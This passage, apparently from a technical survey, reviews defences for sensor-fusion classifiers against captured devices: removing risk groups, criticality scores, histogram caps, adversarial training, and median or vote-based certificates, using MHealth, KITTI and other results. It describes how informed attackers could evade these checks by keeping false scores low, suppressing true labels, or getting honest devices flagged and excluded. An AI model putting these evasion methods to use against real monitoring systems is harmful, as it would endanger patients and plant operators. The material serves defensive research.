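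In the last layer, each activity gets its own sigmoid output, a score between 0 and 1 that doesn't depend on the other scores. Most classifiers use a softmax output, which forces the scores to add up to 1. Suppose walking and climbing stairs look the same without the ankle device. A softmax would give each about 0.5, so the score of the correct label would fall by half even without an attack. With separate sigmoids, both scores can stay high.

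During training, Kurniawan and colleagues removed features at random and used the loss

L = −Σᵢ w(tᵢ) · [tᵢ log yᵢ + (1 − tᵢ) log(1 − yᵢ)]

where yᵢ is the score for activity i, and tᵢ is 1 for the true activity and 0 for the others. They set w(1) = 20 and w(0) = 1, so a low score for the true activity costs far more than a high score for a wrong one.

This weighting changes what the scores mean. If the available readings give an activity a probability p, the score that minimises the expected loss is

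y = 20p / (1 + 19p)

Two equally likely activities each score 0.95, and an activity with a 7% chance still scores 0.60, so a high score is better read as "not ruled out" than as "probable".

Removing channels at random during training may not match the way devices fail. If training removed each channel independently half of the time, all nine ankle channels would be missing in only one example in 512. A defender who expects to exclude whole devices should also remove whole risk groups in training.

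### Comparing the answers

The check uses two thresholds, α and β:

1. Run the model on all the readings and list every activity that scores above α.
2. For each risk group, run the model again without that group.
3. If the score of a listed activity changes by more than β, flag every sensor in the group.
4. If no group is flagged, accept the input as clean.

Three devices require four runs per window. Suppose someone is raising their arms while an attacker forges the ankle readings, and the model gives these scores:

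| Devices used | Walking | Arm raises |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Without ankle | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| Without wrist | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Without chest | 0.70 | 0.30 |

With α = 0.7 and β = 0.1, only "walking" is on the list. Its score changes by 0.96 without the ankle sensor, 0.03 without the wrist sensor and 0.28 without the chest sensor, so the method flags both the ankle and the chest. It flags the chest even though those readings are genuine, because the false label partly depended on them. A technician would inspect the ankle device first, because removing it changes the score the most.

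### Results on the three-device data

Kurniawan and colleagues tested the method on MHealth, attacking the same two people as before. The attacker controlled one device at a time and knew the model. Averaged over all 132 pairs of true and target activities, attacks through the ankle device succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 53% for the wrist and 43% for the chest. An attack counted as successful if the target activity scored above 0.60, even if the true activity did too.

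The detection tests used only successful attacks. The method missed fewer than 3% of them while raising false alarms on no more than 6% of clean windows. At one window every ten seconds, that could mean about 22 false alarms an hour, a problem that a later section considers. These figures come from varying α and β during the evaluation, so a defender who must fix the thresholds in advance may do worse.

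The method identified compromised sensors with an average recall of 0.92 and precision of 0.72. Kurniawan and colleagues prioritize recall because a wrongly suspected sensor only has to be inspected. Flagging all three devices every time would give a recall of 1.00, but its precision would be about a third if attacks were spread evenly, much lower than the method's 0.72.

In some cases it did no better than flagging every channel. When an attacker used the chest device to make lying down look like knee bends, precision was 0.22. Flagging all 23 channels when only the chest's five are compromised gives almost exactly the same precision (5/23). The alarm was correct, but it didn't show a technician which channels were compromised.

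The average recall of 0.92 is harder to interpret, because the simple average of the recalls for each pair of activities is above 0.99. The lowest is 0.79, and nearly all the others are 1.00. The preprint also gives no detection result for some attacks that it lists as always successful, such as changing running to lying down through the ankle sensor. Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata (2024) later published a peer-reviewed article under the same title in *Results in Engineering*, which is worth checking for exact figures.

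### Whether an attacker can avoid the check

Many detectors look for traits that adversarial examples tend to have, but an informed attacker can craft examples without those traits. In a 2017 study that Kurniawan and colleagues cite, Carlini and Wagner evaded every detector they examined. Kurniawan and colleagues argue that their own method relies on a sign no attacker can avoid, because the attack has to change the classifier's answer through the compromised sensors.

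The argument's main point is sound. Once the defender removes the ankle readings, the attacker can't affect the score by changing them. With α = 0.7 and β = 0.1, a false label can pass the check only if the genuine wrist and chest readings alone give it a score above 0.6. This limits the attacker to labels that the readings from the other devices don't rule out.

The protection is weaker when the removed device is needed to tell two activities apart. In the experiment, recall was 0.79 for attacks through the wrist device that changed the classification from standing to sitting. Sitting was still a plausible classification for the model without the wrist readings, so removing them did not always expose the attack. Kurniawan (2024) acknowledges this limit in *Network Forensics of Ransomware and Sensor Integrity in Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis that includes the same experiment.

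An attacker who controls two devices can make them support the same false label. If both the wrist and the ankle falsely indicate running, removing either one leaves the other's false readings in the input. Removing the genuine chest readings may raise the score for running by more than β, which would flag the only genuine device. The defender can add pairs of devices to the list of risk groups, but with 20 devices this takes 211 runs per window. With three devices, a changed answer after removing a pair would still not show whether the pair or the third device is false. The experiment did not test attacks through two devices.

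Nor did it test an attacker who optimises against the removal step. Kurniawan and colleagues trained their attack generator only to make the complete model output the target label. An informed attacker has several other options:

- **Keep the false score low.** If an attack pushes the score close to 1, the other devices must score the false label at about 0.9 to hide it, which corresponds to a probability of 31% under the weighted loss. If the attacker stops just above 0.7, a score just above 0.6 is enough, and this corresponds to only 7%. At α = 0.7, the check does not even examine a label that scores between 0.60 and 0.70, although the experiment counts it as a success.
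- **Suppress the true label.** If the attacker pushes every score below α, the list is empty and the input passes as clean. This would suit someone who wants to hide a fall. The defender can close the gap by also looking for activities whose scores rise sharply when a group is removed.
- **Implicate honest devices.** The attacker can choose a false label that also depends on genuine chest readings, so that removing the chest device changes the answer too. The alarm still sounds, but it no longer identifies the source.

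The sign is therefore unavoidable only if the remaining sensors can rule out the label and the defender removes the right group and compares all the relevant scores.

### Finding the weak pairs in advance

A defender can look for such weaknesses without running any attacks. Kurniawan and colleagues define the criticality of a risk group g for a true activity i and another activity j as

C_g(i, j) = (1/|Dᵢ|) · Σ Y_jᵍ(d), summed over all windows d in Dᵢ

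Dᵢ is the set of clean windows of activity i, and Y_jᵍ(d) is the score for activity j when the model runs without group g. A value near 1 means the model cannot rule out j without that group, so an attack through the group could produce the label j unnoticed.

Most pairs of activities in MHealth had a criticality near zero. These were among the highest:

| Device removed | True activity | Activity not ruled out | Criticality |
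|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle | Walking | Climbing stairs | 0.91 |
| Ankle | Waist bends | Knee bends | 0.63 |
| Wrist | Arm raises | Standing | 0.99 |
| Wrist | Sitting | Standing | 0.97 |
| Wrist | Sitting | Arm raises | 0.92 |

Without the ankle device, the model often gave climbing stairs as a possible activity when the person was walking, but the value for the reverse case, giving walking as possible when the person was climbing stairs, was only 0.21.

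These values are inconsistent with the detection results. If "standing" still scores 0.97 for a seated person when the wrist device is excluded, excluding it can lower the score by at most 0.03, which is too little to trigger an alarm at β = 0.1. Yet the preprint reports a recall of 1.00 for wrist attacks that make the classifier label sitting as standing. The two sets of results may come from separately trained models. The criticality table also has identical rows for the ankle and chest when the person is standing, sitting or lying down, which looks like a copying error. A defender should measure criticality on the exact model that will be deployed, and repeat this after retraining.

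If criticality is too high for activities that the application must tell apart, Kurniawan and colleagues recommend adding sensors and assessing the risks again. A second ankle device would help separate walking from climbing stairs, but not if the same software flaw exposes both devices. They describe this procedure but do not test it on a system with added sensors.

### Removing attacked readings before estimating a sequence

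Some systems use sensors to estimate a quantity over time, such as a vehicle's position, before any classifier receives the data. *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation* (Fang, Blum and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that removes suspicious readings at this stage. The method suits systems in which many sensors measure the same quantity. In the paper's threat model, the attacker can change readings to any value, attack any number of sensors and switch to different ones at every time step.

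An anomaly detector first rejects sequences unlike any in the clean training data, but it does not stop an attacker who substitutes another plausible route. For example, shifting every position by the same distance keeps the shape of the route but puts the vehicle in the wrong place.

The method therefore also uses a random forest to predict what a typical uncompromised sensor should read now, based on earlier readings that passed the checks. It rejects any reading that differs from the prediction by more than a set limit, chosen so that 99.9% of the differences in clean data fall within it. Because the prediction relies on past readings, the method can work even when more than half of the current readings are false, whereas a median of the current readings would fail.

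In simulations, attackers who did not know about this protection replaced the readings of up to 40 of 50 sensors with readings from other routes. The estimation error matched that of an ideal estimator given the list of attacked sensors.

An attacker who knows the limit can place all the false readings just inside it, on the same side, so that each looks acceptable but together they pull the estimate away from the truth. To counter this, Fang and colleagues sort the differences between readings and predictions into a histogram and cap the number in each bin. If too many readings deviate by nearly the same amount, the method discards the excess. The worst attack then fills the remaining space in the bins, starting with the most damaging ones.

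The table gives each version's error under its worst attack, in units of 10⁻⁵. The cap level is the share of clean cases in which a bin stays below its cap, so a lower level is stricter.

| Protection | No attack | 10 of 50 attacked | 20 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% limit only | 2.25 | 21.0 | 40.9 | 83.4 |
| 80% limit, cap level 80% | 4.15 | 12.9 | 25.6 | 44.7 |
| 80% limit, cap level 60% | 5.24 | 12.9 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
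| 80% limit, cap level 40% | 7.14 | 9.31 | 9.33 | 9.33 |

With the strictest cap, attacking more than ten sensors has almost no further effect, because the damaging bins are already full. But when there is no attack, this cap more than triples the error, because the method discards many genuine readings. Fang and colleagues call the increase in error without an attack slight. That description fits their tests with noisier sensors better, where the same three caps raised the error by 9%, 29% and 74%.

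Errors can also build up, because false readings that get through influence later predictions. With the 60% cap and 40 sensors attacked in a consistent direction, the error grew from 18.6 after 150 time steps to 28.0 after 70,000 and 60.0 after 300,000. If the sampling interval was one millisecond, as given for the earlier tests, 300,000 steps last five minutes, so the results do not show how the method would perform over a whole day.

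All the tests used simulated one-dimensional positions, with independent noise of the same size on every sensor. Real sensors of the same model may share errors, which could fill a histogram bin without any attack. The method does not transfer directly to MHealth, whose three devices measure different movements and are too few for a useful histogram. It would suit a plant with dozens of thermometers in one tank.

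### Running with a device excluded

Once the defender suspects a device, the feature-removable model can continue without it while a technician inspects or replaces it. In the three-device test, the model performed as follows without any readings from the attacked device:

| Device excluded | Average precision | Average recall | Lowest precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.94, running |
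| Ankle | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.71, climbing stairs |
| Wrist | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.76, sitting |
| Chest | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.75, knee bends |

(The preprint gives the average precision without the chest as 0.99, but its figures for the twelve activities average 0.97.)

The recall is high partly because the model may output several activities for the same window. A window counts as correctly recognised if the true activity scores above 0.60, even if other activities also score above 0.60. Without the ankle device, the model might output both walking and climbing stairs. A fitness app could record "walking or climbing stairs", while a fall monitor should call for help whenever a fall is among the outputs.

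The defender has to exclude everything the suspect device influences. If the ankle sensor is suspect and a feature combines ankle and wrist readings, the defender must remove that feature or recompute it from the wrist readings alone. They must also remove the ankle readings from the whole ten-second window, including those that arrived before the alarm.

An attacker can exploit automatic exclusion. Someone who controls the ankle device and can make the chest and wrist devices look suspicious might get both excluded, leaving the classifier dependent on the ankle device. The system should limit how many devices it can exclude without human approval. If it flags every device, it should withhold the label or switch to a safe default.

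Excluding one of three devices also removes most of the system's redundancy. If the remaining two later disagree, their readings alone cannot be used to tell which is false, and a classifier that uses only one of them may recognise some activities poorly. The technician should inspect the excluded device promptly, and either find the cause before returning it to service or replace it. In the meantime, the system can keep recording the device's readings as evidence, as long as they do not reach the classifier.

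## Training a classifier to tolerate a manipulated sensor

A system can exclude a device only after the device comes under suspicion. A defender can also train the classifier in advance to give the right label even while one device reports false readings. The usual method is adversarial training, which generates attacks on the model during training and trains it to classify the attacked inputs correctly. Most published versions train against small changes to the whole input, which poorly represent an attack through one captured sensor.

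### A minimum over a maximum

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss on the training data. Mądry and colleagues write adversarial training as

min_θ E[ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over training examples. The inner maximum finds the most damaging change in the budget S for the current weights, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to reduce that damage. In practice, PGD approximates the maximum, the program makes one ordinary weight update on the attacked input, and the cycle repeats.

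For a captured sensor, the budget becomes a choice of risk group and a free hand within it:

min_θ E[ max_{g∈G} max_{δ∈V_g(x)} L(θ, x + B_g∘δ, y) ]

G is the list of risk groups from the threat record and B_g is the mask for group g. V_g(x) contains every change that keeps the group's readings within their valid range and consistent with the other validity rules. For the MHealth recogniser, one training step would be:

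1. Take a batch of windows.
2. For each device, run PGD on that device's channels only, and clip the result to the sensor's range instead of to ±ε.
3. For each window, keep whichever of the three attacked versions has the highest loss.
4. Update the weights on that version and on the unaltered window, so that ordinary accuracy also counts.

The wide range makes the search harder. PGD that starts near the genuine readings may stall before it reaches the dangerous values. Some searches should therefore start from readings that the same device recorded during other activities, which an attacker could replay. PGD also uses gradients from the whole window, so the model trains against an attacker who can see every sensor, which is a cautious assumption.

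Training cannot supply information that the other sensors lack. Suppose a walking window and a stair-climbing window have identical chest and wrist readings and differ only at the ankle. An attacker who controls the ankle device can make the walking window identical to the stair-climbing one. Any classifier must then give both windows the same label, so training can only determine whether it misclassifies the genuine climber or the attacked walker.

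### Small changes everywhere, or any change in one place

Training a classifier to tolerate small changes to every sensor does not necessarily protect it against a large change to one. Suppose a model raises an alarm when a weighted average of three thermometer readings exceeds 80 °C, and the tank is at 84 °C. An attacker who lowers every reading by 1 °C lowers the average to 83 °C, whether the model relies on one thermometer or equally on all three. Training against this attack therefore does not favor spreading the weight across the thermometers.

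An attacker who controls one of the three thermometers can make it report anything from 0 to 120 °C, while the other two still read 84 °C. If all the weight is on the controlled thermometer, the attacker can lower the average to 0 °C. With equal weights the attacker can lower it only to 56 °C, but that still silences the alarm. The median stays at 84 °C whatever the controlled thermometer reports. However, the median gives no special protection against small changes to all three readings. If they are all 80.5 °C, lowering each by 1 °C stops the alarm.

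In a linear model with weights wᵢ, training against the first attack reduces the total weight, Σ|wᵢ| over all features. Training against the second attack reduces Σ|wᵢ|rᵢ over the most dangerous group of features, where rᵢ is the furthest the attacker can move feature i.

In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) found that the choice of training attack made a large difference for detectors that combine a camera with LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distance. They tested early fusion, which merges the two inputs at the start, and late fusion, which processes each input separately before merging them. They measured performance by mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a detector finds objects and places tight boxes around them.

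Training on attacks that could change every pixel cut the early-fusion model's score on clean data from 0.361 to 0.200. It also made that model less robust to all camera attacks except those strong enough to defeat every model. The late-fusion model gained some robustness to whole-image attacks. Both models became much more vulnerable to LiDAR attacks, which the training had not included. Training on LiDAR attacks usually made the models more vulnerable to camera attacks, but to a lesser degree.

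When both sensors were attacked at once, training on attacks confined to the areas around cars almost always gave a more robust model than training on whole-input attacks, even when the test attack covered the whole input. Wang and colleagues think the unrestricted attack was unrealistically strong and made the detector overcautious, so it drew very large boxes. Their training used a single-step attack, which may explain part of the failure, and they tested on only 202 frames. Their restricted attacks also kept each change small, so the results do not show how to defend against an attacker who can write anything to the camera's output.

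### Learning which source disagrees

Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, argued that ordinary robustness training does not guarantee robustness to noise on one source. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, studied an attack on one source instead of noise. They trained the model's fusion component, which combines the sources, to recognise which source disagrees with the others.

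Their model first runs each of k sources through its own feature extractor. An "odd-one-out" network compares the results and outputs k + 1 probabilities: one for each source being the manipulated one, and one for all of them being clean. The model also contains k + 1 small fusion networks. Network eᵢ ignores source i, and the last one uses everything. The combined result is

z = Σ oᵢ·eᵢ, summed over i = 1 to k + 1

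where oᵢ is the odd-one-out network's i-th probability. If that network is sure that the camera is false, nearly all the weight goes to the fusion network that never sees the camera. During training, PGD attacks each source in turn, which produces both the attacked inputs and the correct answers for the odd-one-out network.

The table gives the average precision, in percent, for detecting cars on KITTI, a driving dataset. Alternating training is Kim and Ghosh's method, and gating is another earlier method. Both were retrained on attacked data for this comparison. The last row gives the precision when the attacked source is excluded by hand.

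| Method | No attack | Camera attacked | LiDAR attacked | Stereo depth attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fusion | 93.5 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Alternating training | 71.4 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 9.4 |
| Gating | 89.4 | 57.2 | 46.5 | 41.6 |
| Odd-one-out | 90.6 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 |
| Attacked source excluded | – | 90.4 | 93.2 | 92.8 |

On EPIC-Kitchens, a set of cooking videos with 126 verbs to recognise, the attacks cut the accuracy of ordinary fusion from 59.0% to at most 0.2%, while the new model scored between 46.5% and 48.5%. The attacks were designed with full knowledge of the defence, so hidden gradients alone are unlikely to explain the gain.

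The odd-one-out network works best when the sources carry much of the same information. On KITTI it judged 93.5% to 98.2% of inputs correctly, depending on which source, if any, was under attack. On the cooking videos it recognised only 66.8% of clean inputs as clean. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to lower redundancy in the videos, since sound and movement in a kitchen often carry different information. The chest, wrist and ankle devices probably fall between these two cases, with more overlap during jogging than during arm raises.

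Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about captured devices. The attacks on KITTI changed each value by at most 16 levels out of 256, so the model never trained against a source that an attacker had rewritten completely. The sources also share hardware. KITTI's stereo depth is calculated from camera images, and the motion input for the kitchen videos comes from the same video as the pictures. An attacker who controls the camera could alter two of the three sources together, and the source that disagreed with them would then be the correct one. A defender who adopts the design should give each risk group one branch, however many types of data the group supplies.

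### Training for agreement

Yang, Zou and Xie (2022), in *RobustSense*, an early defence for Wi-Fi sensing, train the model to give the same answer with and without an attack. For each clean recording, the training program makes one copy altered by the fast gradient sign method and another with random noise. The model produces activity probabilities p₀, p₁ and p₂ for the three versions, with average p̄. The program then minimises the usual classification loss on the clean version plus

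L_JS = ⅓ · Σ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄), summed over i = 0, 1, 2

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ. If the model gives "walking" a probability of 90% on the clean and noisy versions and 30% on the attacked one, the average is 70%, and the loss pushes all three predictions towards agreement. A model that always gave the same answer would make this term zero, so the classification loss is needed to keep the model accurate.

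One test attacked a single antenna of a three-antenna receiver used to identify 12 people by their gait. The table gives accuracy in percent. Standard adversarial training here means adding the classification losses on both altered copies.

| Training | No attack | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.8 | 80.0 | 64.3 | 49.5 |
| Standard adversarial training | 89.2 | 79.5 | 71.6 | 68.5 |
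| RobustSense | 95.8 | 92.9 | 88.5 | 82.4 |

Attacking one of the 114 subcarriers had almost no effect on any of the models. (For RobustSense under the antenna attack, the paper's text gives an average of 84.2% and its table 90.0%. The table's average fits the individual results.)

These results show that training on small changes to the whole input can help against small changes to one part, which is easier than the reverse. A captured antenna channel is harder to defend, because an attacker can change its values by much more than 0.3. Malware on the receiver would normally control all three antennas. The fast gradient sign method also takes only one step, so PGD might well have done more damage. As in the adversarial training of CSI models described earlier, the model was trained and tested on the same kind of attack.

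### Training through the preprocessing

A recent study of an industrial classifier shows how to fit the inner attack to the deployed system. The Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, uses bent crystals to steer stray particles into an absorber. As a crystal turns, one monitor records radiation near it and another at the absorber. A neural network helps operators find the right angle by sorting windows of data from the two monitors into three classes: correct alignment, a weaker effect that resembles it, and neither.

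Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, are concerned with the worst plausible noise rather than with an intruder. Changes in the beam disturb both monitors together, while electronic noise affects each separately. They therefore write the change to channel c at time t as

δ(t, c) = ε_com·u(t) + ε_ind·v(t, c)

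where u and v lie between −1 and 1 and ε_com and ε_ind set the size of the shared and separate parts. In their standard test these limits are 0.10 and 0.02 of the channel's standard deviation. The same form could describe interference that reaches several sensors through a common power supply.

Before classification, the system subtracts each channel's mean over the window, divides by its standard deviation and adds zeros at the front to reach 630 readings. An ordinary attack tool would alter the numbers after these steps, so it could change the padding or give a channel a nonzero mean. No real signal leads to such an input. When the tool was used this way, only 9.5% of the test windows seemed to withstand attack. When Fink and colleagues passed the altered signals through the real system, 76.7% withstood it. Training on the tool's output would therefore have relied heavily on inputs that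 cannot occur.

They solved this by putting the preprocessing inside the attack, as in the solution described earlier for computed features. A layer in front of the network takes u and v, adds the resulting change to the raw signal, and then normalises and pads the signal. They used this attack to fine-tune the existing network, continuing its training from its current weights. The table gives the percentage of 296 test windows that the network still classified correctly under PGD.

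| Model | No attack | Half budget | Standard budget | Double budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.9 | 87.2 | 79.4 | 39.2 |
| Fine-tuned | 94.3 | 91.9 | 86.2 | 57.8 |

The improvement without an attack is a single window. The gains under attack are larger, up to 18.6 percentage points, but they are estimated using one type of attack, so a better search might find more errors.

To prepare for a monitor that an attacker controls, a defender would keep the layer but change the budget so that the attacker can alter one channel without limit and the other not at all. Normalisation then matters even more. Adding a constant to a whole window achieves nothing, because subtracting the mean removes it, but a single spike can do a lot of harm. In a window of 100 readings with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, changing one reading to 100 raises the standard deviation to about 10. After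 normalisation, the channel's real variations shrink to about a tenth of their original size.

Operators also look at a sequence of overlapping windows. On one recording, Fink and colleagues found a single change to the signal that hid the correct alignment across a run of neighbouring windows. Training on separate windows does not directly address such a change.

### What adversarial training costs

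The effect of adversarial training on accuracy without an attack varies widely. On KITTI, the early-fusion model of Wang and colleagues scored 0.478 before adversarial training, 0.411 after training on whole-image attacks, 0.398 after whole-LiDAR attacks and 0.446 after restricted attacks on both sensors. The odd-one-out model lost at most three points on the same dataset, though on a different measure. Accuracy rose slightly in the collimator study, which had only 1,689 labelled windows, and its authors suggest that the attacked copies acted as extra training data. A defender who already has plenty of data may not see this gain.

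How much accuracy the model loses also depends on what the sensor under the attacker's control contributes. A model that must ignore any false ankle reading cannot use information that only the ankle sensor provides, even when nobody is attacking.

Training time grows with the number of attack steps and risk groups. Ten steps of PGD need ten gradient calculations, so attacking each of three devices separately takes 30 before each weight update. With 20 devices it takes 200, and also attacking every pair brings the total to 2,100. Attacking one randomly chosen group per batch is faster, but it no longer finds the worst group for each window.

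Fine-tuning an existing model also saves time, and Fink and colleagues found that it worked better than adversarial training from the start. Yang and colleagues left their feature extractors unchanged, so they had to train only 3.3% of the parameters on KITTI, but about 65% on the cooking videos. In both cases, generating the attack still required computing gradients through the extractors. Hardening decision trees can take much less time, because the defender can add altered records once, before training. Vitorino and colleagues created theirs in only a few extra seconds.

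The hardest drawback to measure is that the model's robustness depends on which attacks the defender anticipated. In one set of RobustSense experiments, a model trained with random noise kept 92.4% accuracy under strong noise but only 7.6% under the strongest gradient attack. A model trained with gradient attacks kept 58.3% under that attack but fell to 44.3% under strong noise, below the 51.9% of a model trained without attacks. A later table in the same paper, with randomly chosen attack strengths, shows almost the reverse pattern for gradient attacks, so its rows may be mislabeled. Still, a defender should assume that training a model against attacks on one captured device does not prepare it for attacks on two.

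### Cheaper measures

Some defences need no inner attack. They are listed here roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

Dropping whole sensors in training means setting all the channels of a randomly chosen device to a neutral value in some training windows. This adds almost no training time and teaches the model to work with the remaining devices. The feature-removable model uses a similar method.

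Training with dropped sensors prepares a model for missing data, but not for data chosen by an attacker. Suppose two sensors each read +1 when a person is running and −1 otherwise, and the model outputs "running" if their sum is positive. The model is still always right if either sensor is removed, so training with dropped sensors has no errors to correct. But if an attacker makes one sensor report −3 while the person is running, the sum becomes 1 − 3 = −2 and the label changes. A missing sensor adds nothing to the sum, whereas a manipulated one can push it toward the wrong label as far as the sensor's range allows. Training with dropped sensors includes no examples of misleading readings, so it does not teach the model to discount them.

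Sensor dropout is therefore useful once something else has identified the manipulated device. Otherwise, it helps only a little, by making the classifier depend less on any single device.

In a linear model, a penalty on the sum of squared weights favours spreading weight evenly over redundant sensors. With three such sensors, weights of ⅓ each have a sum of squares of ⅓, compared with 1 for a single weight of 1. A more direct defence against a manipulated sensor is to penalise the largest shift in the model's score that any one group of features can cause. A group's possible shift is Σ|wᵢ|rᵢ over its features, where wᵢ is the weight of feature i and rᵢ is how far that feature can move.

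Giving devices equal weight is not enough if one device's output has no limit. Yang and colleagues also tested a model that averaged the outputs of three separately trained networks. Its accuracy on cooking verbs fell from 56.8% to at most 0.4% when they attacked one source, presumably because one network's output could grow large enough to outweigh the other two. Capping each device's score helps. If scores must lie between −1 and 1 and two uncompromised devices give 0.8 each, a compromised third device can lower the total only to 0.6. However, the model can then no longer learn patterns that appear only in the combined raw readings of several devices.

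**Choosing features that are hard to manipulate.** McCarthy proposes feature selection as a defence for network traffic classifiers, using recursive feature elimination, which repeatedly removes the least useful feature and retrains. This ranks features by their value to the classifier. A defender can add the attacker's side by choosing the set F that minimises

error(F) + λ · exposure(F)

where exposure(F) is the success rate of a worst-case attack through the most dangerous risk group, and λ sets how much accuracy the defender will give up to reduce it. Suppose removing the ankle magnetometer raises the error by half a percentage point and prevents anyone with a magnet from changing the label. Many defenders would accept that trade.

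Summarizing a sensor's readings by their median resists brief interference better than using their maximum, because an attacker has to alter about half the readings to control the median. Neither removing features nor changing the summary does much against altered software on the ankle device, which can rewrite every reading in every remaining channel. Feature selection has to consider the whole risk group, because an attacker who loses one of its features may use another.

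Secure hardware, inspections and spare devices cost money for as long as the system runs, so the defender has to decide which devices to protect first. The criticality measure of Kurniawan and colleagues, described earlier, can help with that choice. It estimates how poorly the other devices rule out a wrong activity when one device is missing. Of the 396 combinations of device, true activity and wrong activity in their MHealth results, only nine exceed 0.5. Five involve the ankle device, three the wrist and one the chest, and the chest value is in one of the duplicated rows noted earlier.

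The model's scores are much higher than the probabilities they correspond to. Without the ankle device, mistaking walking for climbing stairs has a criticality of 0.91, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 34%. A criticality of 0.63 corresponds to only about 8%. Without the wrist device, mistaking arm raises for standing has a criticality of 0.99, which still corresponds to about 83%. These conversions are approximate because criticality averages the scores of many windows.

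Which of these confusions matters depends on the application. A system that estimates energy use from stair climbing should protect the ankle device first, while one that must detect when a patient stands up should first protect the wrist device. Kurniawan and colleagues did not run attacks to test whether protecting devices in order of criticality reduces the danger.

A device with low criticality can still be dangerous. Either of the two redundant thermometers in the earlier example could have a criticality of zero and still silence the alarm, because criticality measures only the danger that would remain if the classifier could ignore a captured device perfectly. A worst-case attack on the current model shows which devices are dangerous now. If the attack succeeds through a device with low criticality, adversarial training by risk group may work. If the device's criticality is high, the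 defender needs another sensor or better protection for the existing one.

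## Guaranteeing a decision against a fixed number of bad sensors

A classifier that withstands every attack in a test may still fail against one that nobody tried. Certified robustness is a proof that a given decision cannot change as long as the attack stays within a stated limit, whatever method the attacker uses. For a system with several sensors, a useful limit is the maximum number of sensors the attacker can control, f. Those sensors may report any values, and the rest are unaltered.

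### Sensors that measure the same quantity

The simplest guarantee comes from taking a median and needs no machine learning. Suppose a tank holds 2f + 1 thermometers, at most f of them report false values, and the system uses the median reading. In sorted order the median is number f + 1, so f + 1 readings, including the median itself, are at least as high as the median. At most f of these are false, so at least one correct reading is as high as the median or higher. By the same argument, at least one correct reading is as low as the median or lower. The median therefore stays within the range of the correct readings.

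With five thermometers, f is 2. If the three good ones read 83.8, 84.0 and 84.3 °C and the two bad ones report 0 °C, the median is 83.8 °C, while the average falls to 50.4 °C. If the bad ones report 500 °C instead, the median is 84.3 °C. With a third bad thermometer, the attacker would control a majority and could set the median to any value.

The attacker can still move the median within the range of the honest readings, which matters if an alarm threshold lies between 83.8 and 84.3 °C. The median is also less precise than the average when there is no attack. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), which discusses using the median to combine monitors, puts its efficiency at 2/π of the average's for normally distributed noise. A large group would therefore need about 57% more sensors to match the average's precision. With only three sensors,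 the median's efficiency is higher, at about three quarters of the average's.

Comparing a median with a threshold is equivalent to taking a vote. If an alarm sounds when the median reading of five thermometers exceeds 80 °C, it sounds exactly when at least three of them read above 80 °C. An acceleration and a heart rate have no meaningful median, but a system can assign a label based on each and count the labels.

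### One model per set of features

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, base a guarantee for mixed sensors on such a vote. Their method, feature partition aggregation (FPA), has three steps:

1. Divide the features into T sets that do not overlap.
2. Train a separate submodel on each set, using every training record but only the columns in that set.
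3. Give each new input to all the submodels and output the label with the most votes. A fixed order of the labels settles ties.

The number of bad features that a decision can tolerate is

r = ⌊(c₁ − c₂ − t) / 2⌋

where c₁ is the number of votes for the winner and c₂ the number for the runner-up. The tie term t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. A false feature reaches only one submodel, so it can change at most one vote. The most harmful change takes a vote from the winner and gives it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. Every other label starts at least as far behind, so the attacker would need at least as many changes to make it win.

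Suppose 11 sensors each have their own submodel, and the vote is 8 to 3. The gap is 5, so the decision is guaranteed against r = 2 bad sensors. Two bad sensors can reduce the lead to 6–5, and a third can reverse it to 5–6.

| Votes | Gap | Bad submodels tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 3 | 1 |
| 2–1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5–0 | 5 | 2 |
| 4–1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3–1–1 | 2 | 1, or 0 if the runner-up wins ties |
| 8–3 | 5 | 2 |

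The formula holds whatever a bad sensor reports. An attacker who rewrites every feature in a submodel's set still changes only one vote. The formula also assumes that an attacker who controls a submodel's inputs can make it output any label. If no possible reading makes the heart-rate submodel output "sitting", the true tolerance may be higher than r.

A close vote among many labels gives a small certificate, even if the submodels that voted for other labels score the winner above the runner-up. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore add a run-off, which Rezaei and colleagues proposed for a related method. The first round selects the two leading labels, and in the second each submodel votes for the one it scores higher. Suppose 5 of 11 submodels vote for walking, 4 for climbing stairs and 2 for cycling. The plain vote has a gap of 1 and tolerates no bad submodel. If both cycling submodels score walking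 above climbing stairs, walking wins the run-off 7 to 4, a gap of 3. The attacker could also push walking out of the first round's top two, but that would take two changed votes, so the decision tolerates one bad submodel.

### Sensors that were bad during training

Most guarantees against poisoned training data cover a limited number of corrupted records, and according to Hammoudeh and Lowd they typically hold only when fewer than about 1% of records are corrupted. They do not help against the attacker described earlier, who controls the ankle device during the training recordings and can alter every record.

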